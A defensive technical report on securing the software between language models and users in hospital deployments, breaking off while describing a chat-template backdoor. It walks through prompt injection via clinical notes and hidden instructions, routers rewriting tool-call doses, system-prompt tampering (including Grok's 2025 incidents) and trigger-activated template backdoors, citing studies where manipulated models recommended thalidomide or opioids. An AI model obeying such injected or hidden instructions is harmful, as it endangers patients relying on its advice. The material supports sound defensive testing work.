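# Securing the software between language models and their users in high-stakes deployments

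## What lies between a language model and its user

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot by itself open a patient's chart, check who has logged in or send a form to a pharmacy. Middleware does that work. The term covers all software that handles a request or a response between the user and the model. Some middleware adds instructions to what the user typed, some fetches documents, some forwards traffic to the company that runs the model, and some turns the model's output into an action in another system. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) treat the model as one element of a larger system that also includes the user interface, databases, and input and output processing. They argue that a security assessment has to consider flaws in all of these elements.

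A hospital can test a model thoroughly, find that it handles drug interactions well, and still not know what its patients will read. The test shows how the model responds to the text the testers sent. When a patient uses the same model, several programs may each change the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the patient.

Hospitals already run assistants of this kind. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offers one called Emmie in its patient portal. *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (Epic, 2026) describes it answering patients' questions from their own charts. Vanderbilt Health has introduced an assistant that asks patients follow-up questions, including about medication, and drafts their message to the care team. In October 2026, Epic also enabled its assistants to fetch information from other companies'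 applications and perform tasks in them (Landi, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, 2026), and each such link puts more software between the model and its user.

### One request through a hospital assistant

A hospital's patient portal might include an assistant that answers questions about medication and drafts refill requests for a clinician to approve. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes that her back hurts, asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and adds that she is nearly out of warfarin. A good answer warns her against ibuprofen, because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. A good refill draft matches her current prescription, for example 2.5 mg tablets. At each step, a component may be able to read her message, change it, redirect it (to another destination, or to a model the hospital did not choose), or execute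 something, meaning cause an action in another system.

Her message starts in the browser on her phone or computer, in a page whose code comes from the portal's vendor. That code reads everything she types and determines where it goes. Any other script the page loads, such as an analytics tool, can do the same, as can any browser extension she has given access to the page. All of them can also change what finally appears on her screen.

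The page sends the message to the application server, which the hospital or the portal vendor runs. This program checks her login, works out which record is hers and holds the credentials for the hospital's other systems. In this example it also contains the orchestration code, which repeatedly calls the model, executes the actions the model requests and returns the results. The application server has all four powers, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to control anything else on the path.

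Inside the server, a wrapper prepares the message. A wrapper is code that adds to or rewrites a user's message before the model reads it, or rewrites the answer afterwards. Here it adds the patient's age and medication list, along with a system prompt containing the hospital's standing instructions, such as never to recommend a change of dose. A wrapper is only meant to read and change text, but it is often a library loaded into the application server's own process. It can then do whatever that process can do, including opening network connections and using the server's credentials.

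The next component, document retrieval, searches the hospital's drug leaflets and the patient's chart for the most relevant passages, such as a page on warfarin, a clinic note or a letter from another hospital, and pastes them into the prompt. The hospital may run the search index itself or rent it. Retrieval reads the question and changes what the model reads, and some of the text it adds comes from people outside the hospital.

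The assembled prompt then goes to a router (also called a gateway, relay or proxy), a service that receives model requests and forwards them to one or more model providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router authenticates the caller, selects a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response as it arrives and records the usage for billing. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists several reasons developers want a router, including managing keys, cutting costs and falling back on a second model when the first fails. The hospital's own IT department or an outside company may run the router. Its job includes redirecting requests, but it can also read and change them.

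The provider runs the model on servers that read everything sent to them and produce the reply. Its staff can alter or replace the model without changing its name. If the hospital instead hosts an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), it takes over this role and must also look after the chat template, a small program shipped with the model that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads.

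For this patient, the model's reply contains an answer about ibuprofen and a tool call, which is structured output that specifies an action, in this case drafting a refill for warfarin 2.5 mg. The model does not execute the call. The reply goes back through the router to the orchestration code, which executes the call by writing the draft into the pharmacy system. The tool it uses may be the hospital's own code or a plugin, a third-party add-on that gives a model tools or instructions. The orchestration code then sends the result to the model so that the final answer can include the fact that the draft is ready. Handling this one message takes four passes through the router, two in each direction.

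On the second of those crossings, a router that changed 2.5 to 5 in the tool call would produce a well-formed refill request for double the dose. Xie and colleagues describe the same problem for coding assistants, where the rewritten call still fits the expected format and the client never receives the original. A router can therefore cause actions in the pharmacy system without having access to it.

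An output filter checks the answer before the patient reads it and can change the text. It might block any dose that does not appear in her record, or remove another patient's name. If the hospital buys the filter as an online service, one more company receives the conversation. The final components are two screens. The patient's browser displays the answer, and the clinician's screen displays the refill draft, in this example without the conversation that led to it.

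### Why encrypted connections do not keep the router out

Each leg of this journey normally runs over TLS (transport layer security), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. TLS stops eavesdroppers on the network from reading a message and exposes tampering, but only between the two ends of a single connection. *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), the internet standard for signing web messages, notes that the path between a client and an application may consist of several independent TLS connections, for example when a gateway or a traffic inspection appliance sits in between. In that case, TLS cannot guarantee the message's integrity all the way from one end of the path to the other.

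The hospital's server opens one TLS connection to the model router, and the router opens another to the provider. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router decrypts the request before forwarding it. The prompt, the response and every tool input and output therefore exist as plain text inside the router while it handles the request, without anyone having to break the encryption. Model routers usually work this way, unlike the network routers that move packets around the internet, which pass encrypted data along without decrypting it. A supplier's statement that it encrypts all data in transit can therefore be true even if the router can rewrite the warfarin dose.

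The hospital's server cannot readily detect such a change because no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, as Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine*. The router can also send requests to a different model from the one the hospital named. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution, where one other model handles every request, from mixed routing, where it handles only some. Copying leaves even less trace than either because, as Wu and colleagues note, a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers.

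### Hashes, signatures and dependencies

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file or message. Changing one character of the input changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash. A hospital can record the hash of the wrapper it tested and compare it with the hash of the running copy to check whether the two are identical, though a match doesn't show that the tested wrapper was any good.

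A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a file or message, and that its contents have not changed since. The signer creates the signature with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature does not show that the signer is honest or that the key was not stolen.

A software dependency is a package of someone else's code that a program needs to run. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a developer who installs one library may bring in dozens more without choosing or reading any of them. Packages generally run with the same rights as the program that loads them, and their faults reach the finished product. Moia and colleagues cite a case in which problems with ChatGPT's open-source dependencies leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

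### How a component turns harmful

The simplest case is a malicious operator who uses the component's existing powers against the hospital. Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers and found that nine injected malicious code. A patch can't fix this, because the software is doing what its operator wants. The hospital has to choose another operator or arrange the system so that the operator never holds the plain text.

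An honest operator can also run compromised code. An attacker may take over a package maintainer's account and publish a poisoned update, or exploit an accidental flaw in the package. Wu and colleagues point to a vulnerability in LiteLLM, an open-source router program, that could expose the credentials it manages even if the operator means to forward every request correctly. Checking the operator's reputation does little to address this risk, so the hospital needs to know which version is running, where it came from and how quickly the operator installs fixes.

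Even a component that honest people control and that runs exactly the code the hospital approved can do damage if outside content misleads it. This usually happens through prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its deployer or user did not give. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that such instructions could sit in imported clinical notes and reach a model through the record system. The demonstrations they cite for this route used web pages and emails, so the hospital version is an extrapolation. It seems a modest one, since the retrieval step in the example copies outsiders' text straight into the prompt. Every hash and signature check would pass during such an attack. The damage would depend on what the system can do, which is one reason Goh and colleagues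 want models to have only the permissions their task requires.

### What makes a deployment high-stakes

How much effort should go into securing this software depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A deployment is high-stakes when an error can cause severe or irreversible harm and the person relying on the answer is unlikely to notice the error.

Utah has a pilot programme in which residents renew prescriptions through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that security researchers, in a test, got the system behind the chatbot to triple a patient's dose of a prescribed painkiller. Other safeguards exist. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that human doctors review every refill order during the programme's first phase, so a wrong dose has to get past a person. The company expects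 to move soon to fully automated refills, which would make a failure in any component between the model and the patient more serious, even though the code in most of those components would stay the same.

The chance that someone will notice an error is easier to overlook. The patient on warfarin asked about ibuprofen because she did not know whether it was safe. If some component turned the warning into reassurance, the answer would read just as fluently and she would have no reason to doubt it. If a public agency's assistant wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify for a benefit, that person may never apply, and then no one will record an error. A misdirected bank payment at least shows up on a statement, though perhaps too late to recover the money.

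Human approval helps only if the human can spot the mistake. Goh and colleagues recommend that an assistant prepare medication changes and that a clinician approve them before they enter the medication list. In the example, a clinician who reads only "warfarin 5 mg, refill" may well approve it. Also showing the current 2.5 mg prescription, taken directly from the record rather than from the assistant's draft, would let the clinician compare the two doses.

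### Turning the walk-through into an inventory

A defender can turn this walk-through into a list with one row for each component. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives a good reason to organise security work this way instead of by type of attack. An input crafted to disturb the model's internal computations and a poisoned document stored in an assistant's memory both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first calls for a fix in the model and the second for a fix in how the system manages memory, so a list of attack types doesn't show the designer where to put each control.

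Each row needs an owner, meaning whoever can change the component, and a version precise enough to reveal a change. It also needs the component's powers. Sutter Health's *Emmie* page offers a useful pattern for that last column, because it tells patients both what the assistant can do (find or summarise information already visible in the chart) and what it cannot (schedule appointments, message the care team, diagnose). An inventory has to go further than a public page and record what each component's position allows, whether or not the component ever uses it. For the hospital assistant the list might begin like this:

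| Component | Owner | Version on record | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal page and its scripts | Portal vendor; an analytics company | Release number; hash of each script | Read, change, redirect |
| Application server with orchestration code | Hospital IT | Hash of the installed build | Read, change, redirect, execute |
| Wrapper library and system prompt | Outside developers; hospital pharmacy team | Hash of the package and of the prompt text | Read and change by design; all four by position |
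| Packages the wrapper pulls in | Several dozen outside maintainers | Full list with hashes | All four by position |
| Document retrieval | Hospital IT; outside authors write some documents | Software version; date of last import | Read, change |
| Router | Cloud company | Software release; date of last settings change | Read, change, redirect; execute through altered tool calls |
| Reseller behind the router | Unknown | Unknown | Same as the router |
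| Model provider | The provider | Exact dated model name | Same as the router |
| Refill tool | Pharmacy system vendor | Version and hash | Read, change, execute |
| Output filter | Outside service | Date of the current rules | Read, change |

The reseller row usually takes the most research. The router that a hospital configured may buy its access from an aggregator, which buys from another supplier, and each of them can decrypt the messages and open a new connection. The hospital's own settings name only the first. Wu and colleagues warn that when several intermediaries handle a request, the final response may reveal a fault without showing which of them caused it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for services that sell model access on their own credentials and do not publicly document their upstream route. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt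 Lenhard, describes resellers who pool access keys from various sources and get their discounts by abusing free trials, sending traffic through unprotected customer-support bots and sometimes using stolen credit cards. A hospital is unlikely to buy from such a seller knowingly, but a subcontractor looking for a discount might, so the contract should require every supplier to name its own supplier of model access and announce any change.

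Indirect packages are easier to find because the tools that install them can usually list them all with their versions. A software bill of materials is a standard format for such a list, and Chu has released a machine-readable schema for AI agents.

The hospital also benefits from writing down which changes it expects. Wu and colleagues observe that a relay may convert formats, cache responses or switch to a fallback model the customer has accepted, all as part of normal service. Without a record of what it agreed to, a hospital that discovers a different model answering its patients will not be able to tell whether the switch was a breach or part of the service. Goh and colleagues would also record the data each system accesses and the ways it could fail, which makes the document longer but probably more useful when something goes wrong.

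Some cells will stay empty at first. It is safest to mark them "unknown" and assume the widest powers the position allows. For example, an unidentified reseller would be treated as able to read and rewrite every message until someone shows otherwise.

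## Testing the assembled system instead of the model alone

An inventory records which components could change a message, but not what a patient reads once they all run together. To find that out, the hospital needs an end-to-end test, in which it sends input through the user's interface and evaluates the output the user receives, with every component in place. Auditors tend not to test this way. In *Caught in the Cascade*, Neumann and Singh describe a field split between technical evaluations of models and assessments of particular applications, with little attention to the "middle layers" that transform inputs and outputs.

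### What a score for the model leaves out

When a user types a message x, middleware turns it into h(x) before the model M reads it. If g is everything that happens to the reply afterwards, the user receives g(M(h(x))), but an evaluation of the model alone measures M(x).

Let H(x, y) be the harm, from 0 to 1, that answer y does to the person who sent message x. A safety score for the model estimates the average of H(x, M(x)) over a set of test messages. Suppose H(x, M(x)) is zero for every message x anyone could send, so the score is perfect.

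The patient on warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen. If h deletes the word "warfarin" and the drug list, the model reads a question from an adult with a sore back and replies that ibuprofen is usually fine. That reply is reasonable given what the model received, but it is dangerous for her. If g discards the model's reply and always returns "yes, that is safe", the model's quality makes no difference. So however well M scores, some h or g can raise the harm of the whole system to the maximum.

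Testing the whole path gives an upper limit on average harm in deployment. If all but a fraction ε of real requests go through the system as it was tested, the average harm is at most the harm in testing plus ε, because each altered request can add at most 1. For example, if the true harm of the tested system is 1 in 1,000 and 5 requests in 1,000 take an altered path, the limit is 6 in 1,000. End-to-end tests estimate the harm of the tested system. Most of the other controls a deployment needs, such as pinning (accepting only one exact version of a component) and signatures, are meant to keep ε small.

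Testing h, M and g separately and adding up the results cannot replace testing the assembled system. A wrapper that writes doses in micrograms is safe with a refill tool that reads micrograms, and a wrapper that writes milligrams is safe with a tool that reads milligrams. If someone swaps the tools, every dose is wrong by a factor of a thousand. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the same structure to prove that no list of approved AI agents can exist such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on the list. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Both proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen in practice.

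### Ordinary middleware already changes the answers

Even without an attacker, the same model can behave differently depending on how a message reaches it. Most evaluators use the provider's API (application programming interface), through which programs call the model directly. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the APIs and the chat websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, covering seven systems and nine benchmarks. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and up to 19 points higher for one system on one reasoning benchmark. Adding approximate copies of the websites' system prompts to the API requests hardly narrowed the gap. Neither the researchers nor a hospital could confirm that both routes lead to exactly the same version of each model, so some of the gap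 may come from the models themselves.

Differences in safety can be much larger. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times through the API and 100 times through the consumer interface. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the consumer interface.

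Middleware does not always add protection, so a test of the bare model can understate the risk of the assembled system. On one of the most dangerous questions, ChatGPT answered 1 time out of 100 through the API and 25 times through its consumer interface, while Claude answered all 100 times through the API and never through its consumer interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with simulated users who showed delusional or conspiratorial thinking. ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface. Their API runs went through OpenRouter, a commercial router, so those runs also involved middleware.

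A harmless-looking line in a wrapper can affect a model's answers as much as a whole interface. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng et al., 2026) tested models on an asthma case that called for emergency care. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words, but never chose the right letter when the prompt demanded a single letter from A to D. GPT-5.2 dropped from 25 correct answers to 4, and two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In a second experiment, with 60 published cases and six models, the effect was smaller and went in the opposite direction. With patient-style wording, forced letters scored 84.4% and free text 78.7%. A hospital that wants its assistant to return a category for the record system cannot predict which of these results it will get, so it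 has to test its own wrapper.

### Lee and colleagues' tampered medical dialogues

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025) gives the clearest measurement of what a hostile h can do to medical advice. Each of its 12 clinical scenarios has a target substance that the model should not recommend. The targets include red ginseng for diabetes, oxycodone for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

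Each dialogue had six turns. The simulated patient described a complaint, went through an assessment, asked for treatment, received the main recommendation at turn 4, then asked about safety and follow-up. In the injected dialogues, the researchers' code added hidden instructions to the patient's message at turn 3, before the model read it. Some instructions used the patient's own details to make the advice look plausible, and others cited fabricated guidelines or research. The control dialogues had no hidden instructions. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each went through every scenario three times in each condition, for a total of 108 injected and 108 control dialogues.

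At turn 4, the models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). The manipulated recommendation persisted at turn 6 in 75 of the injected dialogues (69.4%), after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe. Tampering does not explain all of that persistence, since 10 of 36 control dialogues about opioids also contained a mildly inappropriate recommendation at turn 6. The overall counts are more reliable than the article's breakdown by severity. The breakdown lists 36 dialogues at the highest level of harm, but the scenario table has five scenarios at that level, which would produce 45 dialogues.

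In October 2025, the group ran a small further test on the flagship models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario. Code in the browser added hidden instructions to the first message, as a malicious browser extension could. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five runs out of five, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. None of the models recommended it in their five control runs. Five runs can't establish a rate (five out of five is compatible with a true rate of about half), but they show that using a newer and larger model did not prevent the attack.

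The study has important limits. The researchers' own code played the part of the compromised component, so the 94.4% describes what happens after a compromise, not how likely one is. The main experiment used six lightweight models that newer versions have since superseded, and no clinician stood between the model and the simulated patient. The 94.4% therefore shouldn't be quoted as the failure rate of current models. The researchers also didn't publish the full injected text, which is sensible but makes an exact replication difficult. None seems to have appeared by December 2026, although research on such attacks in medicine has continued, for example in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). The study's design remains useful because a hospital can run the same paired comparison on whatever model it uses today.

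### Two studies of health disinformation that measure different things

In a hospital's assistant, the system prompt is part of h, and whoever controls the wrapper can rewrite it. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this case in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*. Through the APIs of five models, they set system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a convincing, scientific tone. They then asked each model ten ordinary questions twice, such as whether garlic works better than antibiotics. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* lists all ten. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20.

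Members of the same group later tested consumer products in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), typing 90 prompts into each of six public chat services in November 2025. Thirty prompts asked for disinformation directly, 30 asked the chatbot to play a character, and 30 asked for fiction. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Gemini refused all the direct requests but complied with all the character prompts and 28 of the fiction prompts. Copilot and Meta AI each complied with 14 of the direct requests, and Grok complied with 19.

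The two studies don't show that ChatGPT improved, even though it gave 20 false answers out of 20 in the 2025 study and none out of 90 in the 2026 test. The models were different, and the consumer products had their own system prompts and filters. More importantly, the attacker in the 2025 study controlled the standing instructions while an innocent user asked a normal question, whereas in the 2026 test the user was the attacker and requested falsehoods openly or indirectly. A hospital worried about a compromised wrapper faces the first kind of attack, so a supplier's clean result against the second doesn't address its problem.

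In the consumer test, Copilot was running GPT-5 and ChatGPT was running GPT-5.1, yet on direct requests one failed nearly half the time and the other never did. The small difference in model version may explain some of this, but the software that Microsoft and OpenAI put around their models is at least as plausible an explanation.

### Does a robust model make up for bad middleware?

A supplier may argue that a sufficiently careful model will refuse dangerous instructions whatever the middleware adds, and the results from Lee and colleagues partly support this. All six of the injected dialogues that failed to produce the unsafe advice involved Claude 3 Haiku. It refused to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy all three times, and its manipulated recommendations lasted to turn 6 in only 14 of 36 dialogues, compared with 30 and 31 for the other two models. A hospital should prefer a model that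 behaves this way.

The same model still gave the unsafe advice in 30 of its 36 injected dialogues. By the article's counts, these included every run of a scenario involving methotrexate, another drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. The model refused to recommend one notorious drug but did not reliably refuse to give other unsafe advice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a later and much stronger model from the same company, then recommended thalidomide in four of five runs. The researchers had refined the attack by then, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable, but real attackers can be expected to refine their attacks too.

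How well a model resists attack also depends partly on the middleware. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, combined five models with three agent programs, which supply the orchestration code. The attack tried to make each agent install a program that would leak files. With the same five models behind each agent program, it fully succeeded in 12% of runs with one program, 24% with another and 45% with the third. Captured traffic showed that the agent program with the lowest rate added a warning to the incoming message that its sender was untrusted, which may explain the difference. A supplier who removed that warning in an update would weaken the model's resistance without changing the model.

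A robust model reduces the damage from an input transformation h that adds suspicious instructions, but it does little about an h that removes facts or a hostile output transformation g. If the wrapper drops warfarin from the drug list, the prompt looks like any other harmless question, so the model has no reason to refuse. If a router changes 2.5 mg to 5 mg after the model has replied, the model can't prevent the error. Detecting that kind of tampering requires signatures on the message, which are a separate subject.

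### Running the paired test

The hospital can begin by adding an invented patient to the live system. Her record lists warfarin 2.5 mg and is marked so that the pharmacy can't dispense anything to her. A separate test copy of the portal would be safer, but it may use a different router or an older wrapper than the live system. A tester then asks the same question in three ways.

| Run | What the tester sends | Route | What it reveals |
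|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | The patient's question alone | Straight to the provider | How the model behaves without the hospital's additions |
| Reference | The complete prompt that the approved wrapper and retrieval step should produce | Straight to the provider | What the model replies when nothing else interferes |
| Portal | The patient's question, typed into the portal | Through every component | What the patient receives |

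The bare and reference runs should differ, because the hospital added the drug list and its instructions to change the answer. Comparing them shows whether those additions help. The reference and portal runs should agree, apart from chance differences. If they don't, some component is doing something the hospital hasn't approved. For this comparison to be fair, the reference reply has to pass through an approved copy of the output filter, and any tool results in the prompt have to match those from the portal run.

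To bypass the router, the direct runs need the hospital's own account with the provider. They also need the exact model name that the router is supposed to request. The provider's consumer chat app can't replace these runs because it has its own middleware.

Wang and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow. Their software prepared every session and then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so an update between runs could not explain a difference. They opened a fresh chat for each question, switched off memory, repeated every question five times and graded both sides with the same procedure. Cantor and colleagues hid the model's name and the route from the automated grader, then compared 300 of its decisions with human ones and found 96.3% agreement. If the assistant holds long conversations, the test should include them, because Lee and colleagues found effects that lasted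 for several turns.

A model's outputs vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong. The hospital can measure this variation by repeating the reference run and comparing the results, then treat only larger differences as suspicious. Finding rarer faults takes more repeats, and a component with a trigger (a condition that activates hidden malicious behaviour) may behave correctly throughout the test.

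### Comparing the text sent and received

A manipulated answer can look normal, so reading the answers is not enough to detect an attack. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters so that a model would omit the patient's disease from its summaries. An automated grader that saw only the summaries flagged 2 of 50 with one method of delivering the instructions and 1 of 50 with another. Two physicians who read a sample flagged almost none. In a related attack, the model recommended the blood-pressure drug nifedipine in all 50 answers, and the grader flagged none of them because nifedipine looks like a reasonable choice. No answer recommended it without the hidden instructions, so a reviewer who also had the clean answer could see the change at once.

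The group's remedy was to translate the model's internal activity into plain text. This exposed the omission attack in 49 and 45 of the 50 cases, but the most covert version of the drug attack in only 7. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a closed model doesn't have.

The hospital can, however, record the text at each boundary it controls, including at a minimum what the patient typed, what the application server sent to the router, what came back, and what appeared on the screen. Han used a gateway between the agent and the model to store every request and response word for word, with a timestamp, where the agent could not alter them. Han could then tell whether the model had recognised an attack or the surrounding software had blocked it.

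In the hospital's case, the router's own record is weak evidence because the router is one of the components under test. The server's log shows what entered the router, but only the provider sees what came out. If the hospital operates the router, it can briefly send the router's output to a recording program instead of the provider and compare the text that arrives with the text the server sent. An outside operator may not allow this, and the hospital then has to ask the provider for its record of the request or accept that this part of the path is unchecked.

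Prompts are easier to compare than answers. Given the same question and record, the approved wrapper should produce the same prompt except for a few expected fields such as the date, so a program can compare the rest character by character. The doses in a tool call should also match exactly between the server's log and the pharmacy system. Answers vary in wording, so they need a grader, preferably one who sees the portal's answers and the reference answers together.

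### When to repeat the test and what counts as a pass

A test result applies only to the versions in place on the day of the test. The hospital should store the result with a copy of the inventory and repeat the test after any change to a component, including edits to the system prompt. It should also retest on a regular schedule, because some changes are unannounced. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Products can also get worse over time. Copilot rejected every direct request for health disinformation in a 2023 test but complied with almost half in the 2026 study by Modi and colleagues.

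The hospital should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team under pressure to launch will find reasons why a particular failure can be ignored. The choice of measure also matters. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) ran a benchmark of 9,697 medical items on 13 models and graded harm from 0 to 4. It compared the share of attacks that reached level 2 with the share that reached level 3, and defences that lowered the first share did not reliably lower the second. A criterion based only on how many attacks succeed could therefore reward a change that leaves the worst outcomes as common as before.

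The scoring rule also has to cover refusals and borderline answers. An assistant that declines every question about medication would pass a test that counts only dangerous answers, but the warfarin patient wouldn't get her warning. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that, in four emergency cases, every free-text answer scored as too relaxed had recommended seeing a doctor the same day. A clinician should decide before testing whether such an answer is a failure. Answers that the grader can't process should count as failures until a person has looked at them.

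For the warfarin test, a reasonable criterion might require every answer to warn against ibuprofen, every refill draft to say 2.5 mg, and every recorded prompt to match the approved one. A single wrong dose or unexplained change to a prompt would stop the release. The criterion could allow small differences in wording or completeness, with a limit based on how much the reference runs differ from one another.

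The hospital also needs to check that the test catches faults. In an isolated copy of the system, an engineer can make the wrapper drop warfarin from the drug list, or change 2.5 to 5 in the tool call, without telling the people who run the comparison. If they report a pass, the hospital has to fix the test before relying on any of its results.

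## Controlling system prompts and chat templates

The paired test compares the prompt the portal produces with the one the hospital approved, so the hospital needs to approve a prompt and control who can change it. This is harder than managing a document because several programs each write part of what the model reads, and some of them belong to other organisations.

### Who writes the text the model reads

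On the hospital's application server, the wrapper and the retrieval step add text to the patient's question, and the orchestration code adds a description of each tool the model can call, such as the one that drafts refills. The hospital can arrange to read the combined text.

The provider may then add text of its own. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer. When he supplied a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced whatever hidden text contained the date. Another user extracted what appears to be that text, which also sets a default level of detail for answers. xAI also injects "prefix prompts" for Grok models served through its API, and has published them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). A hospital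 that writes its own system prompt may therefore still not know everything the model reads.

The chat template is applied last. It joins the messages into one string and inserts markers that show where each message starts and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a model has no built-in way to distinguish these roles, so it relies on the markers. For a closed model, the provider applies the template on its own servers.

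Developers train models to give text between the system markers more authority than the user's words. The hospital needs this because its rule against recommending a change of dose has to hold even when a patient asks for one. But the model can't check who wrote the text. Anyone who can insert a sentence there can instruct the model with the hospital's authority, and the patient can't see the sentence or overrule it.

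### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

Grok also runs as a bot that replies to posts on the social network X. Someone changed that bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted in full, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review for prompt changes.

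Users were the first to notice, when they asked about unrelated subjects, such as why enterprise software is hard to replace, and got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The false statements continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Detection was easy because the replies were public and obviously off topic. A change that made a hospital assistant slightly too permissive about one drug would be harder to detect, because it would show up in private conversations, one at a time, and each answer would look reasonable.

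xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got past review. A supposed text of the instruction circulated, but it came from Grok itself. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes it with a warning that Grok may have made it up, and mentions a rival theory that the command entered through a tool connected to the bot. A complete log of what the model read would have settled both questions for anyone with access to it.

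xAI promised three remedies: it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code; add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review; and set up a monitoring team working around the clock. The next failure came within two months. Late on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back a set of deprecated instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported.

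xAI only partly kept its promise to publish its prompts. It later ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces its explanation. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Though an experienced reader of Grok's prompts, he had at first blamed a different passage. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute described xAI as regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products. In April 2026, however, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its chat systems. The two accounts conflict, and xAI may have fallen behind on publishing in between.

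Outsiders can't inspect xAI's review process, but the July failure suggests a gap in what such a review covers. The harmful instructions came back through a code update, which a check limited to edits of the prompt file would miss. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, yet the update stayed live for most of that day. Sixteen hours is too slow for a team that was supposed to respond faster when everything else failed. A hospital should give whoever is on duty the authority and a tested procedure to switch the assistant off.

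### How a chat template can hide a backdoor

Most chat templates are small programs written in Jinja2, a language for generating text. They can contain loops, conditions and string operations, and the serving software runs the template on every request. Legitimate templates use these features for tasks such as formatting tool calls or switching a reasoning mode on and off.

A hospital often gets its chat template from people it doesn't know. Developers usually release an open-weight model at full precision, and volunteers then compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The volunteers commonly publish the result as a GGUF file, which bundles the model's weights (its learned parameters) with the template. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. Anyone can download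 such a file, edit the template without changing the weights, and upload the result under a plausible name.

The edit that Fogel and colleagues studied adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may run to hundreds. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. The altered template T′ looks for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message and behaves as follows:

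- if the phrase is present, T′(m) is T(m) with a hidden instruction placed ahead of the deployer's own system prompt;
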